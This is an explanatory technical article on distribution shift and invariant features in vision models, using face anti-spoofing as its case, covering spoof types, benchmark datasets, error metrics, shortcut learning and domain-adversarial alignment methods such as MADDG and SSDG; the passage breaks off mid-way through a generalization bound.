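# Distribution Shift and Invariant Features in Deployed Vision Models, with Face Anti-Spoofing as the Case

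## What face anti-spoofing does and how its errors are measured

Face anti-spoofing is the task of deciding whether the face in front of a camera belongs to a live person or is a copy, such as a printed photo, a video playing on a phone or a mask. The copy is called a presentation attack, or spoof. Industry often calls the task liveness detection, and standards bodies call it presentation attack detection. Face recognition alone does not solve it, because recognition only identifies whose face is shown, and a sharp photo of the right person is a correct match.

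Face anti-spoofing is also an example of a wider problem in computer vision. A model trained on images from certain cameras, rooms and lighting often makes many more errors on images from elsewhere. Researchers call the difference between the training images and the new ones distribution shift. One response is to look for invariant features, which are measurements of an image that stay the same when the camera or lighting changes and still separate live faces from spoofs. This is hard in face anti-spoofing because the evidence is faint and much of it resembles the marks that any camera leaves on a picture.

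### Where the detector sits

*Deep Learning for Face Anti-Spoofing* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways for a face recognition system to use a spoof detector, serial and parallel. In a serial system, the detector runs first, and a face that fails never reaches the recognition step. In a parallel system, the detector and the recognition step both score the face, and the system combines the two scores into one decision.

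The input is usually a single image. Software finds the face in a video frame, cuts it out and resizes it. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Domain-Generalizable Face Anti-Spoofing* (2026) uses crops of 224 by 224 pixels, and *Instance-Aware Domain Generalization for Face Anti-Spoofing* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses 256 by 256. Some detectors take a short video instead, which adds movement as evidence but makes the user wait. The detector outputs a score, and here a higher score means a more live-looking face. The operator sets a threshold, and the system accepts every face that scores at or above it.

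Extra sensors would make spoofs easier to detect. A depth sensor shows that a sheet of paper is flat, and most screens look almost uniformly dark in near-infrared light. But such sensors are expensive and ordinary phones and laptops rarely have them, as *A Survey on Anti-Spoofing Methods for Face Recognition with RGB Cameras* (Ming, Visani and colleagues, 2020) points out. Most users must prove who they are on their own device, so researchers mostly work with the plain colour camera.

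### Attacks and the traces they leave

Ming and colleagues sort the common attacks into photos, video replays and masks. Photo attacks include flat prints, bent ("warped") prints, prints with holes cut in them, and still pictures on a screen. A replay shows a video, so the face blinks and moves. Masks range from folded paper to silicone that imitates skin. Good masks are expensive to make and much rarer than photos and replays.

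A print or replay has been through a camera twice, once when someone recorded the original face and again during the attack, with a printer or screen in between, and each step leaves traces. Paper has a texture that skin lacks. A screen's pixel grid can interfere with the grid of the camera's sensor, producing faint ripples called moiré patterns. Printers and screens also reproduce a narrower range of colours than a real face shows, and glossy surfaces reflect light in places where a face would not. *MSU research on face spoof detection earns international honor* (Michigan State University) describes an early detector that used four such traces: mirror-like reflections, blur and two measures of colour. *Face De-Spoofing* (Jourabloo, Liu and Liu, 2018) treats a spoof picture as a live face plus "spoof noise", uses a network to separate the two, and classifies the picture by the noise.

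Missing depth is another trace of a spoof. A single colour image does not record depth, but a network can learn to estimate it. Many detectors therefore learn to predict a depth map as well as the live-or-spoof label. The target map shows the face's relief for a live face and is all zeros for a spoof. Video adds evidence, including the tiny periodic changes in skin colour caused by the pulse.

None of these traces reveals every attack. According to Ming and colleagues, detectors that look for spontaneous movement catch still photos but miss replays. Depth detectors catch flat objects but generally miss masks. Texture detectors catch photos, replays and crude masks, but may miss a mask with a convincing surface. Pulse detectors catch photos and masks, but not replays of high enough quality to reproduce the pulse's colour changes. Yu and colleagues add that the traces are subtle even to human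 eyes and unrelated to the person's identity. A network trained only on the labels "live" and "spoof" may learn an easier cue instead, such as the visible frame of a screen.

### Layers, channels and features

Nearly all current detectors are neural networks, and the methods for making them robust work on their inner parts, so some vocabulary is necessary.

The network receives an image as a grid of numbers, for instance 256 by 256 positions with three colour values each. A layer is one step of calculation on such a grid. The most common kind, the convolutional layer, slides a small filter (often three positions wide and three high) across the image. At every position, the filter multiplies the numbers beneath it by its own weights and adds up the results. This produces a new grid, called a channel, with high values wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern. A layer with 64 filters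 produces 64 channels. One may respond to edges at a certain angle, another to fine ripples, and another to a reddish tint. The next layer takes all 64 channels as input, so later channels can respond to combinations of simpler patterns.

The numbers that a layer produces for an image are called features. They describe the image, and a final step, the classifier, turns them into the score. The network learns its filters during training. Training starts with random weights, or with weights already trained on another task, and gradually adjusts them to reduce errors on labelled images. If a camera's colour cast separates live faces from spoofs in the training images, a filter that detects the colour cast reduces the error just as well as one that detects paper.

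### Domains and the four datasets

A domain is a set of images captured under similar conditions (camera, resolution, lighting, background and compression). Researchers in this field usually treat each dataset as one domain for convenience, but Zhou and colleagues object that this is coarse, since a single dataset can contain many kinds of lighting and background. The model trains on images from source domains, and a domain is unseen if the model has received no images from it before the test.

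Domain generalization trains a model on source domains to work on unseen ones, without using any target images. Domain adaptation adjusts the model using some target images, usually without labels. Zhou and colleagues argue that target data is not always accessible in real use, whereas Yu and colleagues think that a small amount is easy to get. Whether adaptation is possible probably depends on the product. A company that installs one camera at one gate can collect images there, but a bank whose app runs on every customer's phone cannot collect them for each phone model.

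Four public datasets, known by the letters O, C, I and M, dominate the tests.

| Dataset | Year | People | Videos | Recording cameras | Spoofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O: OULU-NPU | 2017 | 55 | 4,950 | Front cameras of six phones | Prints from two printers, replays on two displays |
| C: CASIA-MFSD | 2012 | 50 | 600 | Three levels of image quality | Warped photos, cut photos, video replays |
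| I: Idiap Replay-Attack | 2012 | 50 | 1,200, plus 100 for enrolment | One laptop webcam | Prints, photos and videos on a phone and a tablet |
| M: MSU-MFSD | 2014 | 35 | 280 | One phone and one laptop | Prints, replays on a phone and a tablet |

The details for O come from the University of Oulu's *OULU-NPU* page and those for I from the Idiap Research Institute's *Replay-Attack* page. For C and M the counts are in two catalogue entries by the US standards institute, NIST's *CASIA Anti-Spoofing Database* and NIST's *MSU Mobile Face Spoofing Database (MFSD)*. (Some papers call C CASIA-FASD, and Yu and colleagues list it under 2011.)

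The datasets differ in camera, lighting, background and print quality, all of which can affect a detector. The webcam used for I recorded only 320 by 240 pixels, half the time with the office lights on and a plain background, and half the time with the lights off, the blinds up and a busier scene. O was recorded with high-resolution phone cameras in three sessions with different light and backgrounds. According to NIST, the prints in M are of much better quality than those in C and I. A detector that has learned the flaws of poor prints from C and I may therefore find few of them in M.

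The standard test is to train a model on three of the datasets and test it on the fourth, which gives four results: O, C and I to M; O, M and I to C; O, C and M to I; and I, C and M to O. Papers from 2026 still use this test, including *DIME* (2026) and *From Intuition to Investigation* (2026), although the main test in the second paper trains on one dataset and tests on eleven. The four datasets are small by current standards; CelebA-Spoof, from 2020, has pictures of 10,177 people. All four also "primarily contain conventional print and replay attacks" (*Primitive-Driven Compositional Forensic Visual Prompting for Open-World Face Anti-Spoofing*, 2026). The test therefore varies the camera, the room and the quality of the spoofs far more than the kind of attack, so a good result is little evidence that a model can detect silicone masks.

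In a harder version, models are trained only on M and I and tested on C or O. Zhou and colleagues report results under both versions for nine domain generalization methods, including their own. All nine did worse on both C and O with two training datasets than with three, and their average error rate rose by 8 to 18 percentage points.

### Counting the errors

A detector can accept a spoof or reject a live face. The false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of spoofs that it accepts, and the false rejection rate (FRR) is the share of live faces that it rejects. The half total error rate, or HTER, is the average of the two at one threshold $t$:

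$$\text{HTER}(t) = \frac{\text{FAR}(t) + \text{FRR}(t)}{2}$$

Suppose that 1,000 live faces and 100 spoofs pass before an invented detector, which scores them from 0 to 1.

| Threshold | Live faces rejected (of 1,000) | Spoofs accepted (of 100) | HTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 (1%) | 40 (40%) | 20.5% |
| 0.5 | 50 (5%) | 20 (20%) | 12.5% |
| 0.6 | 100 (10%) | 10 (10%) | 10% |
| 0.8 | 300 (30%) | 2 (2%) | 16% |

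At a threshold of 0.5, the detector makes 70 mistakes in 1,100 decisions, so it is right 93.6% of the time. A detector that accepted everybody would be right 90.9% of the time, because spoofs are the minority here, but its HTER would be 50%, the same as for guessing. This is why HTER averages the two error rates instead of counting all mistakes together.

The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where FAR and FRR are equal. Here it is 10%, at a threshold of 0.6. The EER is a convenient summary, but finding that threshold requires the labels of the test images, which nobody has in real use.

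Operators often care about one kind of error more than the other. They may decide that the system can reject at most 1% of live users, and then measure the share of spoofs it catches, which is the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate. In the example, a threshold of 0.3 rejects 10 live faces and catches 60 of the 100 spoofs, so the detection rate is 60%, which can't be inferred from an EER of 10%.

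AUC is the area under the curve that plots one rate against the other as the threshold moves, so it doesn't depend on a single threshold. It equals the chance that a random live face gets a higher score than a random spoof. The example has 100,000 possible pairs of a live face and a spoof. An AUC of 95%, which would fit the table, means that the live face scores higher in 95,000 of them. A detector that does no better than chance has an AUC of 50%.

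AUC and HTER can diverge, especially under distribution shift. If a new camera lowers every score by 0.2, the order of the faces stays the same, and so does the AUC. But a threshold of 0.6 now has the effect that 0.8 had before, so the system rejects 300 live users instead of 100. A similar shift may explain two results that Zhou and colleagues report with I as the unseen dataset. An earlier method, SSDG, had an AUC of 94.6% and an HTER of 18.2%, while their own had an AUC of 94.5% and an HTER of 10.6%. The gap in HTER could also come from a difference in the shapes of the two ROC curves. Because HTER depends on the threshold, it is closer to what a user would experience, provided that the threshold is not chosen on the test images. *DIME*, for example, chooses both the threshold and the snapshot, the saved state of the model that it tests, on held-out source data.

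Small datasets also limit how well these measures can distinguish between two methods. M has 70 live videos. If a test scores whole videos, rejecting one more live video raises the FRR by 1.4 points and the HTER by 0.7, so a half-point lead in HTER on M is smaller than the effect of one live video.

Official test programmes use the terms in the international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3, *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023). The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of live faces that the detector classifies as attacks, which is the FRR. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that it classifies as live faces, but the standard defines it separately for each "species" of attack, meaning each way of producing the spoof. Suppose the 100 spoofs in the example were 50 prints and 50 replays,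 and all 20 that got through at a threshold of 0.5 were replays. The APCER is then 0% for prints and 40% for replays, and only the replay rate matters to an attacker. The HTER is still 12.5% and does not show this difference.

Research papers use these terms more loosely. *Review of Face Presentation Attack Detection Competitions* (Yu, Komulainen and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2019 contest that computed APCER as one ratio over all attacks, then averaged it with the error rate for live faces to get the average classification error rate (ACER). This makes ACER the same as HTER. The contest also counted an accepted attack as a "false positive", whereas in the ISO/IEC standard a false positive is a live face that the detector flags. Its main measure was the share of live faces accepted at a threshold that let through one attack in 10,000, and the winning team reached 99.87%. A reader who assumed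 the ISO/IEC meaning would mistake this for the share of attacks caught.

ISO/IEC also warns that error rates measured on one set of attacks "cannot be assumed to be applicable to a different set". Nobody can list every possible kind of spoof, so no test set is representative in the way that a sample of users can be.

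## Why a model trained under some capture conditions fails under others

"Distribution shift" covers several different changes, and a remedy for one may not help with another. To distinguish them, let $x$ be an image and $y$ its label, live or spoof. $P(x)$ is the distribution of images, $P(y)$ gives the proportions of live faces and spoofs, and $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a given image is live or a spoof. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder et al., 2012) defines "dataset shift" as any difference between training and use in the joint distribution $P(x, y)$, which determines all three.

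### New images, new meanings, new classes

Suppose an operator replaces the camera at a gate with one that gives a warmer tint. $P(x)$ changes because the new images look different, but $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same because a printed photo is still a spoof whatever its tint. This is called covariate shift. *Learning Unknown Spoof Prompts for Generalized Face Anti-Spoofing* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to changes in recording device, background and lighting. The shift would not harm a classifier that had the right $P(y \mid x)$ for every possible image. A real network has learned only from the old images, so it has to extrapolate to score the new ones.

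The link between a cue and the label can also change. Suppose attackers at the training sites used good phones while live users sat in front of a poor webcam, so sharp images were mostly spoofs. At a new site, users have good phones and attackers hold up blurry prints, so sharp images are mostly live. If $c$ stands for sharpness, $P(y \mid c)$ has reversed. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call a change in $P(y \mid x)$ with an unchanged $P(x)$ concept shift.

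Whether a new camera causes covariate shift or concept shift depends on what counts as $x$. If $x$ is the whole image, it still contains the paper texture, so a careful observer could label it as before, and the change is covariate shift. If $x$ is only the sharpness that a network relies on, it no longer predicts the label as it did, which is concept shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues also reserve covariate shift for problems in which the inputs cause the label, as when a cardholder's behaviour makes a transaction fraudulent. In medical diagnosis, the disease (the label) causes the symptoms (the inputs). Face anti-spoofing resembles diagnosis, since the object in front of the camera produces the image. By their definitions, a new camera would therefore cause concept shift, because it changes $P(x \mid y)$ but not $P(y)$, although papers on face anti-spoofing nearly always call it covariate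 shift.

$P(y)$ can change too. Dataset I has 1,000 attack videos and 200 live ones, a ratio of five to one, while a banking app might see one attack per 1,000 customers. If an image has features that are ten times as common among spoofs as among live faces, the odds that it is a spoof are 50 to 1 in dataset I and 1 to 100 in the app. HTER does not reflect this change, but the operator will notice it in the number of honest customers the system turns away for every attack it stops.

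A new kind of attack is harder to express in this notation. If $y$ can only be "live" or "spoof", a silicone mask is one more spoof and $P(y)$ may not move at all. The labels have to name the attack: $P(y = \text{silicone mask})$ was zero in training and is now above zero. Jiang and colleagues call this semantic shift. *Primitive-Driven Compositional Forensic Visual Prompting for Open-World Face Anti-Spoofing* puts the two problems side by side in terms of sets. If $\mathcal{Z}$ is the set of capture conditions and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of attack types, with $s$ for the source domain and $u$ for an unseen one, then

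$$\mathcal{Z}^u \neq \mathcal{Z}^s, \qquad \mathcal{A}^u \setminus \mathcal{A}^s \neq \emptyset$$

The expression on the right means that the unseen domain has at least one attack type that the source domain lacks. The paper's working hypothesis is that many such attacks are new combinations of familiar cues. A silicone mask is rigid, reflects light oddly and has the wrong skin texture, and each of these flaws may also occur in some print or replay. To the extent that this is true, a detector may be able to detect attack types that were absent from its training data.

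In practice, the changes often occur together. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought that simultaneous changes in $P(x)$ and $P(y \mid x)$ were rare, and "so hard that we currently consider them impossible to solve". They are right that the problem is unsolvable if nothing else is known, because training data provide no information about a domain in which everything may differ. Any method for unseen domains has to assume that something stays the same, and its success depends on whether that assumption holds.

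### How plain training selects a shortcut

A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data and fails elsewhere. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), pools the data from all training domains and looks for the network with the lowest average error. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Domain Generalization for Face Anti-spoofing*, write it as

$$\min_{\phi,\,\beta} \; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}} R^e(\phi, \beta)$$

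Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of training domains, $\phi$ is the part of the network that computes features, $\beta$ is the classifier on top, and $R^e$ is the average loss on domain $e$, where the loss penalizes wrong or low-confidence answers. The formula has no terms for paper, skin or cameras, so training gives weight to any cue that lowers the average loss.

Pooling datasets can even create spurious cues. Sun and colleagues warn that ERM on mixed domains can use the easiest difference available, such as resolution, blur or the camera, for instance by comparing live faces from a low-resolution dataset with spoofs from a high-resolution one. The standard datasets offer a mild example. C has three spoof videos for every live one and I has five, so a network that recognises the webcam used for I can infer that a video is more likely to be a spoof than one from C, but this cue will be useless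 at the next site.

In an invented example, a network trains on equal numbers of images from two sites, A and B. It can use two cues, each of which indicates "live" or "spoof". Paper texture is correct 80% of the time at every site. Camera sharpness is correct 90% of the time at A and 95% at B, but only 30% at a new site.

| Cue | Site A | Site B | Training average | New site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
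| Paper texture | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Camera sharpness | 90% | 95% | 92.5% | 30% |

If the network can rely on only one cue, ERM selects sharpness, because its error rate in training is 7.5%, compared with 20% for texture. At the new site, the accuracy of the sharpness cue drops from 92.5% to 30%, which is worse than chance. Texture would have given 80% accuracy both in training and at the new site.

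Using both cues does not help. Assume that the two cues' errors are independent at each site. The cues are then right for the following numbers of images out of every 1,000.

| Which cue is right | Training sites | New site |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 740 | 240 |
| Sharpness only | 185 | 60 |
| Texture only | 60 | 560 |
| Neither | 15 | 140 |

In training, the cues disagree on 245 images, and sharpness is right on 185 of them. The best rule for the training data is therefore to follow sharpness whenever they disagree, which gives the same decisions as ignoring texture. At the new site, the cues disagree on 620 images and texture is right on 560, so this rule gets those 560 wrong. The network may accept a print there even if it has learned to detect paper well.

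Ordinary validation would not have caught the problem. Images held back from A and B have the same link between sharpness and label, so the model would score about 92.5% on them too. The only hint in the training data is that sharpness works better at B than at A, while texture works equally well at both. ERM averages over this difference, whereas invariant risk minimization tries to use it. The hint is weak, because a five-point difference between two sites could be chance if the datasets are small, and nothing in the data from either site suggests that accuracy could fall to 30%.

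### When the easier cue beats the better one

In the example, sharpness was the better predictor in training, so even a perfect learner would have used it. Real networks are also biased toward cues that are easy to extract. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a cue's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it. They generated artificial data with two cues, embedded the cues in inputs of 100 numbers, and made one more available by scaling it up. They then compared each trained network with the statistically best classifier for the same data, and counted as bias only the network's excess reliance on the more available cue.

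When both cues were right 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied on it even when it was the less reliable cue. The bias was stronger in deeper networks, and stronger in networks with nonlinear layers than in linear ones. In simple pictures containing a coloured circle and a coloured square, ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers, also relied too heavily on the circle when it covered more pixels, even if the square's colour was more predictive.

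This probably matters for face anti-spoofing. A camera's blur, noise and colour cast affect every pixel of the image, while the edge of a printed sheet or a faint moiré pattern may occupy a small part of it. Hermann and colleagues did not test spoofs, but by their account the camera's effects should be the more available cue.

The order in which a network learns its cues makes these failures worse. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a two-layer network trained on artificial inputs made of plus and minus ones. The label depends on whether the first two entries differ, so neither is informative alone. The third entry is the shortcut, which equals the label in most examples. The network is trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual procedure of making small corrections computed from batches of examples.

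They proved that the weight on the shortcut grows first, and exponentially fast. Once it is large, the network classifies most examples correctly and with a wide margin. Corrections shrink as the network does better on the examples in each batch, so the weights for the true rule hardly grow. By the end of training, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and 0% on those where it does not. Without the shortcut, the same amount of data would have been about enough to learn the true rule.

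The full result requires a nearly perfect shortcut, with a share of exceptions that shrinks towards zero as the inputs get longer. If the share is fixed, like the 5% and 10% at sites A and B, the proof still covers the shortcut's early growth. For the later stage, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer only preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule as well but keeps the shortcut. It would then be like the network in the example, which has both cues available but relies on the wrong one.

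Researchers disagree about how much the early preference for simple cues explains. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) argues that this preference describes the start of training but does not explain why the network fails to learn a more predictive, stable cue later. Its explanation is that standard training tends to find a boundary with the widest possible margin around the training examples, which can favour a shortcut even when the stable cue is just as simple. If this is correct, longer training will not fix the problem, but changing the loss might.

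There is also no obvious layer to repair. Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, compared vision networks trained on skewed data with networks trained on clean data, and measured how much each layer contributed to the loss of accuracy on clean test images. The shallow layers contributed mostly by encoding the shortcut, and the deep layers mostly by losing the real cue.

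### The failure on face datasets

Face anti-spoofing researchers found the problem early. In *Can face anti-spoofing countermeasures work in a real world scenario?* (2013), de Freitas Pereira, Anjos and colleagues trained three published detectors on one of the datasets I and C and tested them on the other. One detector compared the movement of the face with that of the background. Another used local binary patterns (LBP), a hand-designed description of texture that records whether each pixel is brighter or darker than its neighbours. The third, LBP-TOP, extended these patterns over time. They always set the threshold on held-out data from the training dataset. The table gives the HTER in per cent.

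| Detector | Train I, test I | Train I, test C | Train C, test C | Train C, test I | Train both, test I | Train both, test C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 11.8 | 48.3 | 30.3 | 50.3 | 24.1 | 43.3 |
| LBP | 15.5 | 57.9 | 23.2 | 47.1 | 19.1 | 45.9 |
| LBP-TOP | 8.5 | 61.3 | 23.8 | 50.6 | 10.7 | 42.0 |

The best detector on I was the worst on C. Its HTER of 61.3% means that reversing every decision would have reduced the error to 38.7%, so at that threshold its scores were associated with the wrong class, as sharpness was at the invented new site. Adding C to the training data helped, but the error on C stayed above 40%. De Freitas Pereira and colleagues suspected that I dominated the joint training because it has twice as many videos. They also noticed that the two texture detectors used about 35% of the training examples as reference points for their decision boundary, a sign of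 overfitting.

Both the capture conditions and the attacks changed in this experiment, so it does not isolate the effect of the camera. Dataset C contains warped photos and photos with the eyes cut out, and dataset I contains neither.

Ten years later, the comparison by Zhou and colleagues still included detectors of this kind, along with a plain neural network trained only to separate live faces from spoofs. The HTERs below are percentages from the standard test.

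| Detector | Unseen O | Unseen C | Unseen I | Unseen M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain binary network | 29.6 | 34.9 | 34.5 | 29.3 |
| Colour texture | 63.6 | 30.6 | 40.4 | 28.1 |
| Multi-scale LBP | 50.3 | 54.3 | 50.3 | 29.8 |
| LBP-TOP | 53.2 | 42.6 | 49.5 | 36.9 |

The plain network was wrong about a third of the time. The hand-made features were often close to guessing on O and I, although colour texture slightly beat the network on C and M. On O, colour texture had an AUC of 32.7%, far below chance. A badly placed threshold cannot explain an AUC that low, which means the order of the scores had largely reversed.

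These figures make a poor baseline for judging newer methods, however. Zhou and colleagues built their method on a more modern network, which reached 19.8% on O when they trained it without their additions. That network did include instance normalization, which rescales each channel separately for every image and so removes some of the camera's influence. Part of the gap between 29.6% and the best published results therefore comes from a better network and a standard component.

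In *Generalized Presentation Attack Detection*, Costa-Pazo, Jiménez-Cabello and colleagues (2019) tried to find out which change makes detectors fail. They merged ten datasets and labelled every video by attack, type of camera, lighting and size of the face. A colour-texture detector had an HTER of 6.3% when trained on data from all ten datasets. When they held one dataset out and tested on it, the HTER ranged from 0% on two small sets of rigid masks to 40% on a set that included silicone masks.

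They then held out one property at a time. When one type of camera was left out of training, the HTER on that type was 7.4% for digital cameras, 9.1% for phones and tablets, and 12.2% for webcams. Face size mattered more, but only when the test faces were smaller than those in training. A detector trained on medium and large faces had an HTER of 25.5% on small ones and rejected 47% of the live people, while one trained on small and medium faces had an HTER of 8.3% on large ones. This fits the idea that small faces lack the fine skin texture the detector had learned to expect.

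The detector did worst when several conditions changed at once. Its HTER was 41.1% when it was trained on good cameras and easier attacks, then tested on poor cameras, bad lighting and better spoofs. These tests use different images and amounts of training data, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. They suggest that a new brand of camera is a smaller problem than a loss of detail or several changes at once.

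### Hospitals, wildlife cameras and eye clinics

Other vision systems fail in the same way. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) is a set of tests built from real changes of site. One test is to detect whether a small patch of a microscope image of lymph node tissue contains tumour. Hospitals stain and scan their slides differently. A network trained on slides from three hospitals correctly classified 93.2% of other patches from those hospitals and 70.3% of patches from a new one, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers chose the new hospital because its images looked the most distinctive, so this is closer to a hard case than an average one.

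Another test in *WILDS* uses photos of animals from fixed wildlife cameras. The background at each camera hardly changes, so a network can associate it with a species. The test measures macro F1, which balances missed animals against false identifications and counts every species equally. The network scored 47.0 on new photos from the cameras used in training, but 31.0 on photos from new cameras. Plain accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%, so much of the drop in macro F1 came from rare species. The mix of species also differs from place to place, so $P(y)$ changed along with the images.

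Larger models trained on far more slides still encode which hospital an image came from. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined ten public models that turn tissue images into general-purpose features. They measured whether images with similar features tended to share a biological type or a hospital of origin. Biological type had the stronger influence in only one of the ten models, and only slightly. When classifiers built on these features mistook one cancer type for another, the errors arose because the features made the image resemble others from the same hospital.

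In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied a Google system in use at 11 clinics in Thailand. The system looked for eye damage caused by diabetes in photographs of the retina, which come out best in a dark room. Only two of the clinics had a dedicated screening room that staff could darken. In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images because their quality was too low. Its designers had made it reject such images to avoid wrong diagnoses, so the change in capture conditions led to missing results, and patients with ungraded images might have to travel to see a specialist. A spoof detector could likewise reject poor images and prompt the user for another, but it would turn away more live users.

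## Making features or classifiers the same across training domains

If a network's features reveal which dataset an image came from, training can remove that information. This is called alignment because it makes the features of different domains overlap. Adversarial alignment trains a second classifier, the discriminator, to predict an image's domain from its features, while training the network to produce features that make those predictions worse. If a good discriminator can only guess the domain, the live-or-spoof classifier cannot use the domain as a cue either.

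### Adversarial alignment step by step

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, describe a network with three parts: the feature extractor $\phi$, the classifier $\beta$ and the discriminator $D$. For an image $x_i$ from domain $e_i$, $D$ outputs a probability for each domain. The domain loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the right one:

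$$L_{\text{dom}}(\phi, D) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log D_{e_i}(\phi(x_i))$$

With three domains, a perfect discriminator has a loss of 0, and one that always answers "one third each" has a loss of $\log 3$, about 1.10. If $R$ is the ordinary loss on the labels, the whole objective is

$$\min_{\phi,\,\beta}\;\max_{D}\;\; R(\phi,\beta) - \lambda\, L_{\text{dom}}(\phi, D)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the domain loss counts. Each training step has three parts:

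1. The network computes features for a batch of images, and $\beta$ and $D$ make their predictions from them.
2. $\beta$ changes slightly to lower the label loss, and $D$ changes slightly to lower the domain loss.
3. $\phi$ changes to lower the label loss and raise the domain loss. With step size $\mu$, the update is

$$\phi \leftarrow \phi - \mu\left(\frac{\partial R}{\partial \phi} - \lambda\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{dom}}}{\partial \phi}\right)$$

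Standard training software lowers every loss, so the minus sign before $\lambda$ needs a workaround. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) put a "gradient reversal layer" between the features and the discriminator. The layer passes the features on unchanged. When the software works backwards through the network to calculate how each weight should change, the layer multiplies the discriminator's signal by $-\lambda$.

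When $\lambda$ is zero, $\phi$ and $\beta$ train as in ERM. If $\lambda$ is very large, the features lose anything that differs between domains, including evidence of a spoof.

Ganin and colleagues designed the method for domain adaptation. They demonstrated it on points in a plane, where the source data was two classes forming interlocking crescents and the target was the same pattern rotated by 35 degrees. A plain network did not fully adapt to the rotated points. The adversarial network classified them all correctly, but its training had included 300 unlabelled rotated points. In domain generalization, no target data is available during training, so the discriminator can only compare the source domains with each other.

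### MADDG and SSDG

Shao, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-adversarial Discriminative Deep Domain Generalization for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, applied the idea to faces in a method called MADDG. It first trains a separate feature extractor $M_i$ on each source dataset and then freezes it. Next it trains one shared extractor $\phi$ on all the images, with one discriminator $D_i$ per dataset. $D_i$ receives either shared features or features from $M_i$, and outputs the probability that they are shared:

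$$\min_{\phi}\max_{D_1,\dots,D_N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log D_i(\phi(x))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x_i}\big[\log\big(1-D_i(M_i(x_i))\big)\big]\Big)$$

The shared features therefore have to resemble all the specialised ones at once. Shao and colleagues hoped this would favour cues common to all the datasets, such as the properties of paper and screens, over cues like the screen frame visible in some of C's attacks. MADDG also learns to predict depth maps and uses a triplet loss, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes live faces and spoofs apart.

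MADDG's HTER averaged 23.1% over the four standard tests, compared with 32.1% for the plain binary network. Removing the discriminators raised the average to 29.1%. Removing the depth maps instead raised it to 37.8%, so depth supervision, which uses no information about domains, mattered more than alignment. More than half of the discriminators' benefit came from the test on I, where they cut the HTER from 36.5% to 22.2%. On O they cut it only from 29.6% to 28.0%.

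In *Single-Side Domain Generalization for Face Anti-Spoofing*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2020) argued that MADDG aligned too much, because it aligned spoofs as well as live faces. Live faces in every dataset are pictures of real people, so their features should be fairly easy to bring together. Spoofs differ in material and method as well as in camera. For example, a discriminator can recognise dataset C by the edges of its cut photos, and alignment would then train the network to ignore those edges.

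The SSDG method gives the discriminator only live faces. The weight $\lambda$ on the discriminator's signal starts at zero, because that signal is mostly noise before training, and reaches 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 halfway through. SSDG divides the images into four groups, one for all live faces and one for the spoofs from each of the three datasets. A triplet loss pulls each group together and pushes the groups apart. SSDG also rescales every feature vector to the same length, because the length otherwise depends on image quality.

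Aligning only live faces avoids another conflict, caused by the different shares of live videos in C (a quarter) and I (a sixth). If a feature separated live faces from spoofs perfectly, a discriminator could label every live face "C" and every spoof "I", and be right 54% of the time when the two datasets are weighted equally. Aligning all the faces would therefore penalise a perfect feature, unless the training batches from both datasets had the same proportions of live faces and spoofs.

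Jia and colleagues compared SSDG with a baseline that aligned both classes. They used two feature extractors, MADDG's and the more modern ResNet-18. The table gives the HTER in per cent.

| Network | Faces aligned | Unseen M | Unseen C | Unseen I | Unseen O | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDG's | Live and spoof | 17.1 | 28.0 | 20.9 | 26.3 | 23.1 |
| MADDG's | Live only | 16.7 | 23.1 | 18.2 | 25.2 | 20.8 |
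| ResNet-18 | Live and spoof | 9.5 | 12.8 | 12.9 | 16.5 | 12.9 |
| ResNet-18 | Live only | 7.4 | 10.4 | 11.7 | 15.6 | 11.3 |

Aligning only live faces was better in all eight comparisons, by about two points on average. The baseline also used a different triplet loss, so the gain is not due to the discriminator alone. Changing the network lowered the average by about ten points, far more than the difference between the two alignment methods.

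### What the theory covers

The argument for alignment comes from a bound on the error in a new domain. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a set $\mathcal{H}$ of possible classifiers, a source domain $S$ and a target domain $T$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier $h$ in the set satisfies

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\hat d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} + 4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m') + \log(2/\delta)}{m'}} + \varepsilon^*$$

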